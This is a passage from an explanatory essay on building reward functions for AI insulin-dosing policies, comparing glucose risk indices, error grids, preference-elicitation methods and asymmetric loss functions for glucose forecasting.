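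These constants are worth checking before reuse. *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients* prints the first as 3.35506, apparently a slip, which lowers every score by about 11% but leaves the ratios between scores unchanged. The difference is more serious in *Model Predictive Control of glucose concentration in subjects with type 1 diabetes* (2008), where Magni, Raimondo and colleagues published the constants 24.7159, 0.3043 and 1.6156. An hour at 54 mg/dL equals about 2.7 hours at 250 with the 2007 constants, but about 1.9 hours with the 2008 constants. Largely the same team published both sets within a year, for the same control problem. The choice now matters beyond the original simulations because developers train dosing policies on both families of function, Kovatchev's in *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026) and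 Magni's in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* (2020).

### The Glycemia Risk Index

In *A Glycemia Risk Index (GRI) of Hypoglycemia and Hyperglycemia*, Klonoff, Wang and colleagues (2023) let clinicians set the trade-off. They collected 14-day sensor tracings from 225 insulin-treated adults and recruited 330 clinicians who each reviewed at least 20 such tracings a month. Pretesting showed that a clinician could compare five tracings at a time, so the clinicians ranked them in blocks of five, from best to worst. They saw only the tracings and were not told what should count. Each tracing appeared in 22 blocks, so it received 22 ranks, from 0 for the best in its block to 4 for the worst.

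The team averaged the ranks, sorted the tracings by their averages and converted the order into percentiles, with 0 for the best tracing and 100 for the worst. They then looked for a formula that would predict the percentile from seven standard summary statistics. Three of the seven largely duplicated the others. The remaining four are percentages of time: VLow (below 54 mg/dL), Low (54 to 69), High (181 to 250) and VHigh (above 250). Linear regression produced the weights:

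GRI = 3.0 × VLow + 2.4 × Low + 1.6 × VHigh + 0.8 × High

Any total above 100 becomes 100. A person who spends 5% of the time very low, 10% low, 15% very high and 20% high scores 15 + 24 + 24 + 16 = 79.

The index has a correlation of 0.95 with the clinicians' percentiles and typically differs from them by about 9 points. Time in the target range, the usual single measure, typically differs by about 12 points, and it can be far off because it treats lows and highs alike. Among tracings with about half the time in range, the clinicians' percentiles ranged from 44 to 97.

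Klonoff and colleagues highlight two people with type 1 diabetes whose nearly equal scores, 76 and 75, show how stark the trade-offs can be. The first had no hypoglycaemia but spent only 31% of the time in range. The second spent 55% of the time in range but 8%, almost two hours a day, below 54 mg/dL.

### The index as preference learning

This is effectively a reward model. Ranking the five tracings in a block amounts to ten pairwise comparisons. A tracing's rank is the number of the other four that the clinician judged better, so its average rank divided by four is the share of comparisons it lost. The regression fits a scoring function with four features to these results.

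These numbers work out to 990 blocks, or three per clinician. Klonoff and colleagues describe a balanced design in which every pair of tracings appears together twice, but 22 blocks of five give each tracing only 88 comparisons, and there are 224 other tracings. At least 60% of the pairs can never have been compared directly. This is less serious than it sounds because two tracings can be compared indirectly through others ranked against both, but a tracing's average rank still depends partly on which tracings shared its blocks.

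The percentiles lose more information because they discard the size of every gap between tracings, whereas a logistic curve flattens extreme gaps gradually. Neighbouring tracings are always just under half a point apart, even when one is catastrophically worse than the other. The worst tracing gets 100, and it would still get 100 if the patient had fallen into a coma every night. Adding a few such patients to the data would tend to lower the fitted weight on time below 54, because their time below 54 would be far above everyone else's while their target stayed at 100.

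The cap on the finished index again hides differences among the worst cases. A patient who is very high 55% of the time and high another 15% already scores 100, so spending 72 minutes a day below 54 would add nothing to the score. A policy trained on the capped index would get no reward for preventing this patient's lows if the highs stayed the same.

Even below its cap, the index flattens some differences in severity. It gives 53 mg/dL the same weight as 30, whereas Kovatchev's function assigns them risks of 19 and 59. Because the index counts shares of time, 20 minutes at 25 mg/dL in an otherwise perfect fortnight scores 0.3 out of 100. Kovatchev's indices also dilute short emergencies, because they are averages over time.

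The correlation of 0.95 is also a weak check on the weights for hypoglycaemia, because these 225 people varied much more in time spent with high glucose than with low. The standard deviation was 12.9 percentage points for time above 250 and 2.0 for time below 54 (VLow). Raising the weight on VLow from 3.0 to 4.0 would raise the score of a tracing with VLow one standard deviation above the mean by two points relative to an average tracing, well within the usual error of nine.

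### How many hours at 250 equal one hour at 54?

| Reading (mg/dL) | Kovatchev risk | Magni risk (2007 conditions) | Glycemia Risk Index weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 36.4 | 84.3 | 3.0 |
| 54 | 18.5 | 48.0 | 2.4 (3.0 just below) |
| 70 | 7.8 | 25.0 | 0 (2.4 just below) |
| 112 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 180 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 0 (0.8 just above) |
| 250 | 22.4 | 17.6 | 0.8 (1.6 just above) |
| 400 | 57.0 | 56.3 | 1.6 |

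Dividing a scale's score at 54 mg/dL by its score at 250 mg/dL gives the number of hours at 250 that it treats as equal to one hour at 54. This is 0.8 hours on Kovatchev's scale and 2.7 on Magni's. The Glycemia Risk Index weights time below 54 at 3.0 and time above 250 at 1.6, a ratio of 1.9.

Suppose a slightly larger evening dose would bring two hours at 250 down to the ideal reading, but would also lower one otherwise ideal hour to 54. The larger dose is much better under Kovatchev's function, since it removes 44.9 units of risk and adds 18.5. It is worse under Magni's, where it removes 35.3 and adds 48.0. If the readings are instead just above 250 and just below 54, the larger dose is slightly better under the Glycemia Risk Index, removing 3.2 and adding 3.0.

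Kovatchev's rate is below one because of the two symmetry assumptions. They make 70 as bad as 180 and 20 as bad as 600, so the readings in between must also pair off. A reading of 50 is then as bad as one of 250, which makes 54 slightly better than 250. Most clinicians would presumably reject pairing 50 with 250, but it follows from two assumptions that each sound harmless. Magni and colleagues pair 50 with 400 instead, which makes 250 comparatively mild. Their rate is lower at more extreme readings, where an hour at 47 is only as bad as about 2.1 hours at 300.

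The 1.9 is an average over two wide bands, weighted by these patients' readings, and the rate jumps at the band edges. Readings of exactly 54 and 250 mg/dL fall in the milder bands, where the rate is 2.4/0.8, or 3.0. If the high reading were 251, the rate would be 1.5, and if the low reading were 53 instead, it would be 3.75. Ordinary sensor error is far larger than these 1 mg/dL changes. A policy trained on a step function can also gain a great deal of reward by holding someone at 54 instead of 53, which does the person almost no good.

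Other scales widen the range. The Glycaemic Risk Assessment Diabetes Equation, one of 36 metrics that Williams and colleagues review, counts an hour at 54 as much as about 0.55 hours at 250. Dawnbringer, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Development of a three-dimensional scoring model*, rescaled Kovatchev's two indices using 82,114 days of data from a Swedish hospital, so that the worst 2% of days would get the worst score. The cut-offs for adults were 8 on the low index and 32 on the high index. One unit of low risk therefore counts as much as four units of high risk, and an hour at 54 counts as much as 3.3 hours at 250. This rate depends on how rare bad lows were at that hospital, and each one would have counted for less if they had been more common.

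### Whether clinicians share an exchange rate

The weights of the Glycemia Risk Index reflect the average judgement of clinicians, which could hide real disagreement. Dawnbringer and colleagues measured agreement among five experienced diabetes doctors. In one test, the doctors picked the more alarming of two daily glucose curves, chosen to differ in just one of hypoglycaemia, hyperglycaemia or variability. Agreement was good, with a kappa of 0.61, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The doctors' majority vote matched the ranking from Kovatchev's indices in 87.5% of the hypoglycaemia pairs and 96.9% of the hyperglycaemia pairs.

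In another test, the five doctors saw a single day and had to decide which of the three problems was the most alarming. Kappa fell to 0.29, and the average doctor disagreed with the majority on 10 of the 30 days. The two kappas are not strictly comparable, because choosing among three labels is a different task from choosing between two curves, and five doctors is a very small sample. But the doctors agreed less on the second question, which is much closer to asking for an exchange rate.

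The doctors did agree well about which of two fortnights was worse overall (kappa 0.76) when they could see the standard table of summary statistics. When they judged the same pairs without the table at least four weeks later, kappa was 0.61. Dawnbringer and colleagues suspect that the doctors relied heavily on the table, whose entries have official targets. If so, some of the consensus among clinicians comes from the guideline they share, and 330 of them provide less evidence than 330 independent judges would.

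### Error grids

Unlike all of these indices, which score a person's glucose level, an error grid scores a mistake, making it the closest thing in diabetes care to a table of asymmetric harm in the strict sense. It was originally designed to judge glucose meters. One axis shows the true glucose and the other the meter's reading, and each cell has a letter grading the harm that would follow if the patient acted on the reading. If the true value is 50 mg/dL and the meter shows 200, the patient may inject insulin when their glucose is already low, so the cell gets the worst letter. Confusing 200 with 350 is an equally large error but matters much less, because insulin is the right response to both.

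*The hypoglycaemia error grid* (Worth, Dunne and colleagues, 2022) recounts how error grids developed. The Clarke grid of 1987 puts readings within 20% of the true value in zone A. Larger errors fall in zone B if they would not lead to wrong treatment, and in zone C if they would cause unnecessary treatment. In zone D the meter misses a dangerous high or low, and in zone E it confuses one with the other. Critics objected to where the boundaries lay and to how few clinicians had drawn them. The Parkes grid, designed in 1994 and published in 2000, drew on 100 clinicians and defined its zones by clinical risk instead of percentage error. The surveillance error grid, built from clinicians' answers to a range of scenarios, followed in 2014. The newest grid comes from the Diabetes Technology Society, a professional association that also backed the Glycemia Risk Index.

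The four grids grade the same errors differently. *Accuracy of continuous glucose monitoring during noncardiac surgery* (Janssen, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared 340 sensor readings from surgical patients with blood samples and plotted them on all four grids. The Diabetes Technology Society grid rated seven of the errors as moderate risk or worse and the surveillance grid rated six, but the Parkes and Clarke grids rated only one each. These counts are tiny, but they show that a claim such as "over 99% of errors were acceptable" depends partly on the choice of grid.

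The choice of patient matters even more. Worth and colleagues built a grid for children with congenital hyperinsulinism, whose bodies make too much insulin. They asked 14 specialists to rate hypothetical sensor errors from A (no risk) to D (severe), and averaged the answers over 10,000 combinations of true and measured glucose. The older grids rate missing a very high glucose level as very risky, because a person who injects insulin would skip a needed dose. These children don't inject insulin, so the same error does them little harm. Missing a slightly low level can harm them, because families treat any reading above 63 mg/dL as safe. In 1,441 paired readings from ten children, the Parkes grid rated 84 missed lows as carrying no risk, while the new grid rated none of them that way.

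The method of Worth and colleagues would transfer well to dosing. A designer could put the dose a person needed on one axis and the dose the policy gave on the other, then ask specialists to grade each cell with a letter for each kind of patient. Raters would judge the error itself, so their answers would not depend on whether a reckless dose happened to turn out well. The letters only rank the errors, though, so someone would still have to decide how many B errors equal one D error.

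### Expert opinion and outcome data

Klonoff and colleagues say their study's most important limitation is that the index is based on clinicians' rankings rather than patients' later outcomes. They still expected it to predict long-term complications because it correlates strongly with time in range (−0.91), which other researchers had already linked to complications. That argument supports only the weights for high glucose. In their data, time in range had a correlation of just 0.01 with time below 70, so its link to complications doesn't show whether 3.0 and 2.4 are the right weights for lows. The Diabetes Technology Society (2022), which paid for the study, nevertheless listed predicting outcomes in intervention studies among the index's uses.

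Later evidence has filled little of the gap. Di Martino, Angelino and colleagues (2025), in *The Glycemia Risk Index (GRI) as a Biomarker for Subclinical Endothelial Dysfunction*, measured cells that help repair blood vessels in 132 adults with type 1 diabetes. People with higher scores had fewer of some types of these cells, while HbA1c showed no such link. But the study measured participants only once, the counts did not fall steadily from the best risk zone to the worst, and only nine participants had any small-vessel complications. Di Martino and colleagues also cite observational studies that link high scores to complications of both small and large blood vessels. If the weights for high glucose were roughly right, we would expect the total score to be linked to vascular disease, probably even if the weights for low glucose were badly wrong. In their July 2026 review, Williams and colleagues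 find that many composite measures still lack standard thresholds or a clear relationship to clinical outcomes.

A single set of weights also may not suit every patient. The clinicians who ranked the 225 tracings could not tell which patients had impaired awareness, so their weights average over patients with and without it and may be wrong for both groups.

A clinician who ranks one tracing below another is combining a guess about what will happen with a view of how bad it would be. Where outcome studies exist, as with the low index and severe episodes, designers should prefer them to the clinician's guess. But these studies cannot determine how bad an outcome is, so they should not simply replace clinicians. Suppose, with invented figures, that an hour at 54 carries a 1 in 50,000 chance of a coma and an hour at 250 adds a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of kidney failure. If a coma and kidney failure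 are equally bad, one hour at 54 is as bad as 20 hours at 250. If kidney failure is ten times worse, one hour at 54 is only as bad as two hours at 250.

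## Asking people for trade-offs they can answer

To learn how bad a coma is, a designer has to ask raters what they would give up to avoid one, or ask them directly for a number, because neither outcome studies nor plain comparisons show this.

| Method | Example question | What the rater has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Standard gamble | Would you accept 10 more hours at 250 mg/dL to escape a 0.5% risk of a severe episode? | Judge small probabilities |
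| Time trade-off | Would you rather live 27 years in full health or 30 years with monthly lows? | Picture a whole life and give up part of it |
| Choice experiment | Which of these treatments would you take, given their risks? | Weigh several risks at once, many times over |
| Severity rating | How bad was this night, from 1 to 5? | Use the numbers so that 4 means twice as bad as 2 |
| Reward curve | Draw a line under this glucose record, high where control was good | Place every moment on one fixed scale |

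### A worked gamble

Suppose a rater is indifferent between 10 extra hours at 250 mg/dL for certain and a 0.5% chance of a severe episode. If S is the harm of the episode, counted in hours at 250, then

10 = 0.005 × S, so S = 2,000

The rater never has to compare the episode directly with a mild high, so this method avoids the unanimous answers that make ordinary comparisons useless for extreme harms. It assumes that ten hours at 250 are ten times as bad as one hour, and that the rater weighs a harm by its stated probability.

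People often give small probabilities too much weight. If this rater feels 0.5% as 2%, their indifference means 10 = 0.02 × S, so the episode is worth only 500 hours to them, but the designer divides by 0.005 and records 2,000. A rater who truly equates the episode with 2,000 hours but has the same distorted sense of risk would accept 40 hours at 250, and the designer would record 8,000. The recorded harm is four times too large in both cases. This error is unsafe because a policy that gives lows four times too much weight will hold back insulin and leave people with high blood sugar.

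The choice of probabilities also limits what raters can express. *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures* (Robinson, Breckons and colleagues, 2025) asked 302 British adults to value seizures caused by brain tumours, which are a fairly close analogue of severe hypoglycaemia. It varied the risk in steps of 10 percentage points. With those steps and a certain harm of 10 hours at 250, every rater who puts the episode above 100 hours would switch between 0% and 10%, so their answers wouldn't distinguish 200 hours from 20,000. One solution is to fix the risk at a level people can picture, such as 1 in 100, and vary the number of hours instead.

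When health economists ask people to choose between gambles, the worst outcome is usually death. The rater chooses between living in some state of health and a treatment that restores perfect health with probability p and otherwise kills. The p at which the rater is indifferent is the *utility* of the state, on a scale from 0 for death to 1 for perfect health. This works badly for mild harms. Rashiq, Edlund and Dick (2006), in *Utilities of the Post-anesthesia State derived by the Standard Gamble method*, asked 100 adults awaiting surgery about pain, nausea and other after-effects of an anaesthetic. The median utilities were all very close to 1, with no significant differences between them, because hardly anyone would risk death to avoid brief discomfort. A fifth of the volunteers could not show that they understood the task.

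Robinson and colleagues therefore valued single seizures with a *chained* gamble. The rater first gambles between death and an intermediate "anchor" state, which gives the anchor a utility H_A. The rater then gambles between the anchor and the seizure, and the two answers combine as

H = p + (1 − p) × H_A

The anchor averaged 0.318, a day with a convulsive (tonic-clonic) seizure 0.522, and a day with a seizure in which the person stays aware 0.607. Individual answers had standard deviations of nearly 0.4, so people disagreed across most of the scale. The team had hoped to recruit 100 people with experience of seizures, but only eight finished the survey, so the published values come only from the general public.

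Chaining would suit insulin dosing. To use invented figures, suppose the rater who equates a severe episode with 2,000 hours at 250 is also indifferent between a certain severe episode and a 1% chance of permanent brain injury. The brain injury is then as bad as 100 episodes, or 200,000 hours at 250. Two questions that the rater can answer cover a range that no number of plain comparisons could. But errors multiply, so a fourfold distortion in each gamble becomes a sixteenfold distortion in the total.

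### Giving up years of life

A time trade-off measures utility without asking about probabilities. Someone who is indifferent between 27 years in full health and 30 years with diabetes and monthly episodes of low blood sugar gives that condition a utility of 27/30, or 0.9. Evans, Khunti and colleagues put such questions to people in five countries and calculated how much each episode per year lowers utility (*Health-related quality of life associated with daytime and nocturnal hypoglycaemic events*, 2013).

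| Respondents | Non-severe, day | Non-severe, night | Severe, day | Severe, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public (8,286) | 0.004 | 0.007 | 0.057 | 0.062 |
| Type 1 diabetes (551) | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.047 | 0.051 |
| Type 2 diabetes (1,603) | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.060 | 0.078 |

By the public's figures, a severe daytime episode is as bad as losing about 21 days of healthy life and a non-severe one is as bad as losing a day and a half, so one severe episode is as bad as about 14 non-severe ones. Other studies give a much lower ratio. *Patients' and informal caregivers' perspectives on self-management interventions for type 2 diabetes*, an overview of reviews, reports losses of 0.159 for major and 0.045 for minor hypoglycaemia, a ratio of 3.5.

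Time trade-off questions are also hard to answer. Of the 10,087 members of the public who completed the survey, 1,178 failed a test question in which one option offered both better health and a longer life. Another 623 rated diabetes without lows as worse than diabetes with every kind of low. Evans and colleagues excluded both groups.

The answers barely respond to the number of episodes. One severe daytime episode a year lowered utility by 0.082, and four lowered it by only 0.105. Four non-severe daytime episodes a year and twelve received exactly the same utility. *Economic evaluation of insulin glargine compared with human insulin for youth* uses a curve that Lauridsen and colleagues fitted to these data for non-severe lows at night, in which x episodes cost

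0.0221 × x^0.3277

On this curve, a hundred episodes are only 4.5 times as bad as one. This may be because people get used to lows. But each respondent valued only one frequency for each kind of episode, so nobody compared four episodes with twelve, and many may have reacted to the idea of having lows at all without thinking much about the number.

Putting this curve into a reward would be risky. The first low of the year would carry a penalty of 0.022 and the tenth about 0.0016, so the policy would have the least incentive to protect the people who have the most lows. Repeated lows blunt the warning symptoms of later ones, which is a reason to protect these people more. The values also apply to lows that people notice, but the glargine evaluation had to use them for lows detected by a sensor, some of which caused no symptoms. A policy trained on sensor readings would have the same mismatch.

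Such numbers should be checked against those for other illnesses. *The long-term cost-effectiveness of oral semaglutide versus empagliflozin and dulaglutide in Portugal* combines the Evans values with a loss of 0.055 for a heart attack and 0.164 for a stroke. By these figures, a severe low is about as bad as a heart attack. Few doctors would agree, and the figures probably look similar because they come from different methods. The review that supplied the heart attack figure favoured a standard questionnaire about current health, while Evans and colleagues asked people to imagine living with the episodes and the worry about them.

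None of these studies put a value on an hour spent at 250 mg/dL. They help a designer weigh severe lows against milder ones, but the designer still needs a separate question to compare lows with highs.

### Choice experiments with stated risks

In a choice experiment, people choose repeatedly between treatments with different risks and benefits, and researchers fit a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected the choices. The model is essentially Bradley-Terry applied to features. It can be used to value extreme harms because the harms are presented as small risks, such as a 2% risk of a severe episode, and people disagree about whether to accept them.

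Fischer, Sadler and colleagues (2025) gave 583 Germans with type 2 diabetes twelve such choices each in *Analysis of patients preferences in type 2 diabetes mellitus second-line drug treatment*. They report that nausea risk mattered most and that severe hypoglycaemia was among the less important risks. But they showed nausea risks of up to 50% and hypoglycaemia risks of only up to 4%, to match the ranges in clinical trials. Dividing each effect by its range changes the order of importance.

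| Risk | Range shown | Effect of the whole range | Effect per percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nausea | 0–50% | 4.66 | 0.09 |
| Nerve damage | 0–15% | 3.06 | 0.20 |
| Heart attack | 0–7% | 1.36 | 0.19 |
| Stroke | 0–4% | 1.10 | 0.27 |
| Severe hypoglycaemia | 0–4% | 1.09 | 0.27 |

Per percentage point of risk, respondents gave severe hypoglycaemia about three times as much weight as nausea. They also gave it the same weight as a stroke, which is hard to believe. Fischer and colleagues showed the risks of hypoglycaemia and stroke at 0, 1, 2 and 4%, and the estimates for the two are nearly identical at every level. Respondents may have reacted mostly to the percentages and less to what they described. None of them took insulin, so most had probably never had severe hypoglycaemia.

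The effect of a risk was also far from proportional to its size. Going from 0 to 1% reduced a treatment's appeal by 0.47, while each percentage point between 2 and 4% reduced it by only 0.16. Scaled up to a 100% chance of a severe episode, the first figure gives a harm of about 47 and the second gives 16. People seem to put extra value on eliminating a risk, so to get a usable exchange rate, a designer should include several non-zero risks and be wary of any estimate that relies on the step from zero.

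### Whose judgement should set the scale?

Patients and physicians make different trade-offs. Xiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Is There Any Difference in Preferences Between Patients and Physicians?*, ran the same choice experiment with 1,784 Chinese patients with type 2 diabetes and 168 physicians. The risk of mild or moderate hypoglycaemia accounted for 14.7% of the importance in patients' choices and 22.9% in physicians'. Part of this gap arises because out-of-pocket cost took up 31.6% of the patients' total. Without cost, the shares become roughly 21% and 27%.

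Patients valued removing a 30% risk of hypoglycaemia about as much as having a drug lower HbA1c, a measure of long-term glucose control, by 2.5 percentage points instead of 0.5 (1.11 against 1.18). Physicians valued removing the risk 2.8 times as much as the better control (0.98 against 0.35), although the 0.35 is imprecise. An objective built from the physicians' answers would therefore keep people's glucose noticeably higher than these patients want.

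Physicians also disagreed with each other. Xiang and colleagues sorted them into six groups. One group (15%) focused on avoiding hypoglycaemia, while another (21%) cared less about it than about stomach trouble, weight and the heart.

Levy, Christensen and Johnson (2008), in *Utility values for symptomatic non-severe hypoglycaemia*, found that people with diabetes gave slightly higher utilities to life with lows than people without diabetes did. They may have adapted, or they may know that most lows pass. Either way, the people who will live with a policy have the best claim to judge how bad its outcomes are, provided they understand them. Clinicians and outcome studies are better sources for how likely each outcome is. Better questions for patients are being developed. *Development of a new health-related quality of life measure* describes a questionnaire designed with people who have hypoglycaemia,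 though the scoring needed to turn its answers into utilities had not yet been developed.

Some outcomes also need to be judged by people other than the patient. Nobody can describe a fatal episode of low blood sugar from experience, parents have to answer for small children, and a driver who passes out endangers people whom insulin surveys don't ask.

Averaging the answers can hide those of the people at greatest risk. Suppose 90 raters judge a severe episode to be as bad as 200 hours at 250 mg/dL, and ten who live alone and no longer notice their lows judge it to be as bad as 20,000. The mean is 2,180 hours, about a ninth of the ten raters' figure. The median is 200, so their answers don't affect it.

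Rescaling can shrink their answers even further. Whitfill and Slocum, who asked raters how much they would pay for a better response, suggest dividing each person's amounts by the standard deviation of that person's answers. Suppose one rater scores a mild low at 1 and a severe one at 10, while another scores them at 1 and 1,000. A plain average makes the severe low about 500 times as bad as the mild one. After rescaling, both raters put the severe low at about 2, and the average makes it only about 19 times as bad as the mild one. Whitfill and Slocum correctly note that rescaling one person's values never changes that person's choices, and their theory concerns a single developer's preferences. But in a group, rescaling changes how much each person counts.

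A plain average is also flawed, because one rater who exaggerates can dominate it. It is better not to average over differences that have a medical cause. If the ten raters fear lows because they have impaired awareness, the state should include awareness, and the reward should give lows more weight for people whose awareness is impaired. Any remaining disagreement is about values, and the designer should publish its spread and defend the number chosen.

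### Drawing the reward by hand

Ratings and drawn curves are quicker to collect than answers about gambles, but the numbers may not mean what the designer assumes. Whitfill and Slocum point out that a score of 5 out of 5 is not meaningfully five times as good as a 1.

*Flexible Blood Glucose Control* applies the drawing method to insulin dosing with a system called PAINT. The patient draws a line under their past glucose records, and its height ranges from +1, where dosing matched their goal, to −1, where it went strongly against it. A neural network learns to predict this height from the glucose, insulin and carbohydrate data by minimising the average squared error. In the experiments, the network trained on about three weeks of labelled data and then labelled about six months of records.

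Before PAINT uses these labels, it trains a safe policy π₀ on Magni's risk function. It then looks for a policy π that maximises

λ × Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − π₀(s))²

where Q is the return that the learned reward predicts for a dose in state s. The second term penalises any dose that departs from the safe policy. The patient controls λ with a slider, and a higher setting gives their preferences more influence.

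The researchers tested PAINT on three virtual patients (an adult, an adolescent and a child). They compared it with a PID controller, a standard design in commercial pumps that adjusts insulin according to the gap between current and target glucose. The goal was to increase time in range, reduce time below range or reduce variability. PAINT did better on all three measures, and the researchers report 15% less glycaemic risk on Magni's scale.

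Most of that reduction came from the time-in-range goal, where the risk total fell from 34,489 to 24,180. The researchers had tuned the PID controller for each goal and allowed its risk to rise as high as 35,000, so on this goal PAINT was compared with a deliberately aggressive setting. With no target to meet, the PID controller's risk was 20,730, below PAINT's average of 23,030 across the three goals. On the goal of reducing time below range, which matters most for asymmetric harm, PAINT's risk was slightly higher than the PID controller's (23,420 against 23,320).

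The labels came from formulas, and no patient drew any of the curves. One formula gave 1 to readings between 70 and 180 mg/dL and 0 to everything else, so 40 counted as no worse than 190. The resulting policy still had a fairly low risk, presumably because the safe policy supplied the asymmetry that the labels lacked. PAINT also kept working when the researchers reversed 80% of the labels. They count this as a safety advantage because it protects against careless labelling, but it also suggests that the labels had limited influence, so a patient with unusual but well-founded fears might struggle to change the policy.

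In another test, the labels favored more insulin in the two hours before regular meals. Time in range after meals rose from 33.2% to 44.2%, but the policy achieved this by giving more insulin *after* the meals. Doses before meals varied little in the stored records, so PAINT had few examples to learn from.

The fixed scale is a more basic problem for severe harms. If a severe episode scores −1 and is as bad as 2,000 hours at 250 mg/dL, each of those hours should score −0.0005. On a drawing area 200 pixels high, the smallest visible step is 0.01, which is twenty times too large. The largest ratio a patient can draw is therefore 100, with the high at −0.01 and the severe episode at −1. Because the reward adds up over time, a long episode can still accumulate a large penalty, but a brief catastrophe can't.

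### Judging the night or the decision

Suppose someone takes far too much insulin at dinner, then happens to eat a large dessert, and their glucose stays at a healthy 110 mg/dL overnight. A rater who looks only at the glucose curve will approve of the dose.

The usual preference model has the same blind spot. It assumes that raters compare *partial return*, the sum of the rewards within each record. The alternative, which Knox and colleagues proposed, is that raters compare *regret*, the amount by which each action fell short of the best one available:

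regret = Σ [V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ)]

V* is the expected return from a state if every later decision is optimal, and Q* is the expected return if the person first takes action a and decides optimally afterwards.

Suppose an ordinary night scores 0, a slightly better one 1 and a severe episode −1,000. A cautious dose always gives the ordinary night, while a reckless dose gives the better night 95% of the time and a severe episode the other 5%. When the reckless dose gives the better night, its partial return is 1 and the cautious dose's is 0, so the partial-return model predicts that 73% of raters will prefer the reckless dose. But the reckless dose's expected return is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 1,000, or about −49. Its regret is therefore 49, and the regret model predicts that raters will reject it almost unanimously.

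Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted people's real preferences better than partial return and led to better learned rewards, which suggests that people tend to judge by regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) shows that when raters judge by regret but the algorithm assumes partial return, the algorithm learns how good each action is compared with the best alternative and treats that as the reward. This could be a serious error for severe harms, because a harm that no decision could have prevented, such as an unforeseeable coma, has no regret and would look harmless.

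A designer can teach raters to choose as a preference model assumes, rather than look for a model that fits them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2026), tested this with a simple game in which a vehicle collects coins and heads for a goal. Displaying each route's partial return or regret moved people's choices towards that measure. Training people to calculate the measure did too, though each training group had only ten people. When the raters moved to a different game, training in partial return still had an effect but training in regret did not. The researchers suspect that calculating regret tired people out. Untrained raters' choices were also closer to regret than to partial return, which left less room for improvement.

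Changing only the question had weaker effects. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" shifted choices significantly towards partial return. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" shifted them slightly towards regret, but this could have been due to chance. The decision-making question also had no significant effect in a version of the game with random events, which resembles insulin dosing more closely. Each group had only nine or ten people, so these experiments could easily have missed modest effects.

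Another difficulty in transferring the training to insulin dosing is that everyone in these experiments learned the game's true rewards before making any choices. In insulin dosing, the designer is still trying to find out what the true rewards are.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting both kinds of judgement, since partial return shows that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while regret shows that buying the ticket was a mistake. For insulin, a designer could ask raters which night went worse and, separately, which dose was the better decision given what the person knew at dinner. For the second question, the glucose curve should end at the moment of the dose so that raters can't see how the night turned out.

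## Fitting the model so that severe harms are not underestimated

Even with good answers from raters, the fitted model will make errors. If it rates a dangerous night as mild, the policy may cause severe low blood sugar, whereas rating a mild night as dangerous leads the policy to give somewhat too little insulin. When some errors are worse than others, statisticians choose the estimate with the lowest expected loss, which is usually not the most accurate one.

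### Estimates that lean towards the cheaper error

Suppose a program forecasts glucose half an hour ahead and a dosing algorithm treats the forecast as the truth. An overestimate leads to too much insulin, so say that each mg/dL of overestimate costs 5 and each mg/dL of underestimate costs 1. *Quantile loss* charges exactly these amounts. For an estimate x and a true value y, the loss is

5(x − y) if x is too high, and (y − x) if x is too low

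Raising x slightly adds 5 per mg/dL whenever the true value is below x and saves 1 whenever it is above. At the best estimate these balance:

5 × P(y < x) = 1 × P(y > x), so P(y < x) = 1/6

The best estimate is therefore the 1/6 quantile, the value that glucose will fall below one time in six. If forecast errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20 mg/dL, this is about 19 mg/dL below the mean. For someone whose glucose drops 50 mg/dL per unit of insulin, this shift reduces a correction dose by about 0.4 units. It lowers the expected loss from 47.9 to 30.0 but makes the forecast less accurate, raising the average size of the error from 16 to 23 mg/dL.

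LINEX loss (short for "linear-exponential") lets the imbalance grow with the size of the error. For an overestimate d = x − y, it is

L(d) = b(e^(ad) − ad − 1)

where a sets how lopsided the loss is and b only sets its units. With a positive, the cost of an overestimate grows exponentially, while the cost of a large underestimate (negative d) grows roughly in proportion to its size. Setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives

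e^(ax) × E[e^(−ay)] = 1, so x = −(1/a) × ln E[e^(−ay)]

For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this simplifies to x = μ − aσ²/2. With a = 0.1 and σ = 20, the best estimate is 20 below the mean.

The two shifts are nearly equal here, but they differ more as the forecast gets less certain, because the quantile shift is proportional to σ and the LINEX shift to σ². *Blood Glucose Prediction with Variance Estimation Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (Martinsson, Schliep and colleagues, 2019) reports typical errors of 18.9 mg/dL at 30 minutes and 31.4 at an hour. With these errors as σ, both losses would lower the 30-minute forecast by about 18 mg/dL, but quantile loss would lower the one-hour forecast by 30 and LINEX by 49. With a = 0.1, LINEX penalizes an overestimate of 10 mg/dL about twice as heavily as an equal underestimate, and an overestimate of 40 about 16 times as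 heavily. This rising ratio is closer to how harm from insulin errors grows than the fixed ratio of five in quantile loss.

Martinsson and colleagues trained a network that outputs a standard deviation with every forecast. A designer with such a network can apply either formula afterwards, without retraining it when the costs change.

Whether it is more dangerous to overestimate or underestimate glucose depends on who uses the forecast. *Machine learning-based glucose prediction with use of continuous glucose and physical activity* treats overestimates as more dangerous. *Time-Aware Multimodal Sensor Fusion for Blood Glucose Forecasting in Non-Diabetic Adults* instead doubles the penalty for underestimating glucose above 160 mg/dL. Both choices are reasonable, since adults without diabetes don't inject insulin and the main danger of a bad forecast for them is missing high glucose.

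### Glucose forecasts trained on clinical weights

Several groups have trained glucose forecasters to account for the clinical harm an error could cause. An early version by Del Favero and colleagues multiplied the squared error by a weight based on a smoothed Clarke error grid. This reduced dangerous predictions for virtual patients but somewhat lowered average accuracy. Martinsson and colleagues tried the same loss on data from six real patients and, to their surprise, saw no improvement. They suspect the data had too few extreme readings to learn from.

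De Bois, El Yacoubi and Ammi (2020), in *Integration of Clinical Criteria into the Training of Deep Models*, extended the idea to the direction in which glucose is moving, since a forecast that shows glucose rising while it is really falling can mislead a patient even if the value is nearly right. For each forecast, their loss is

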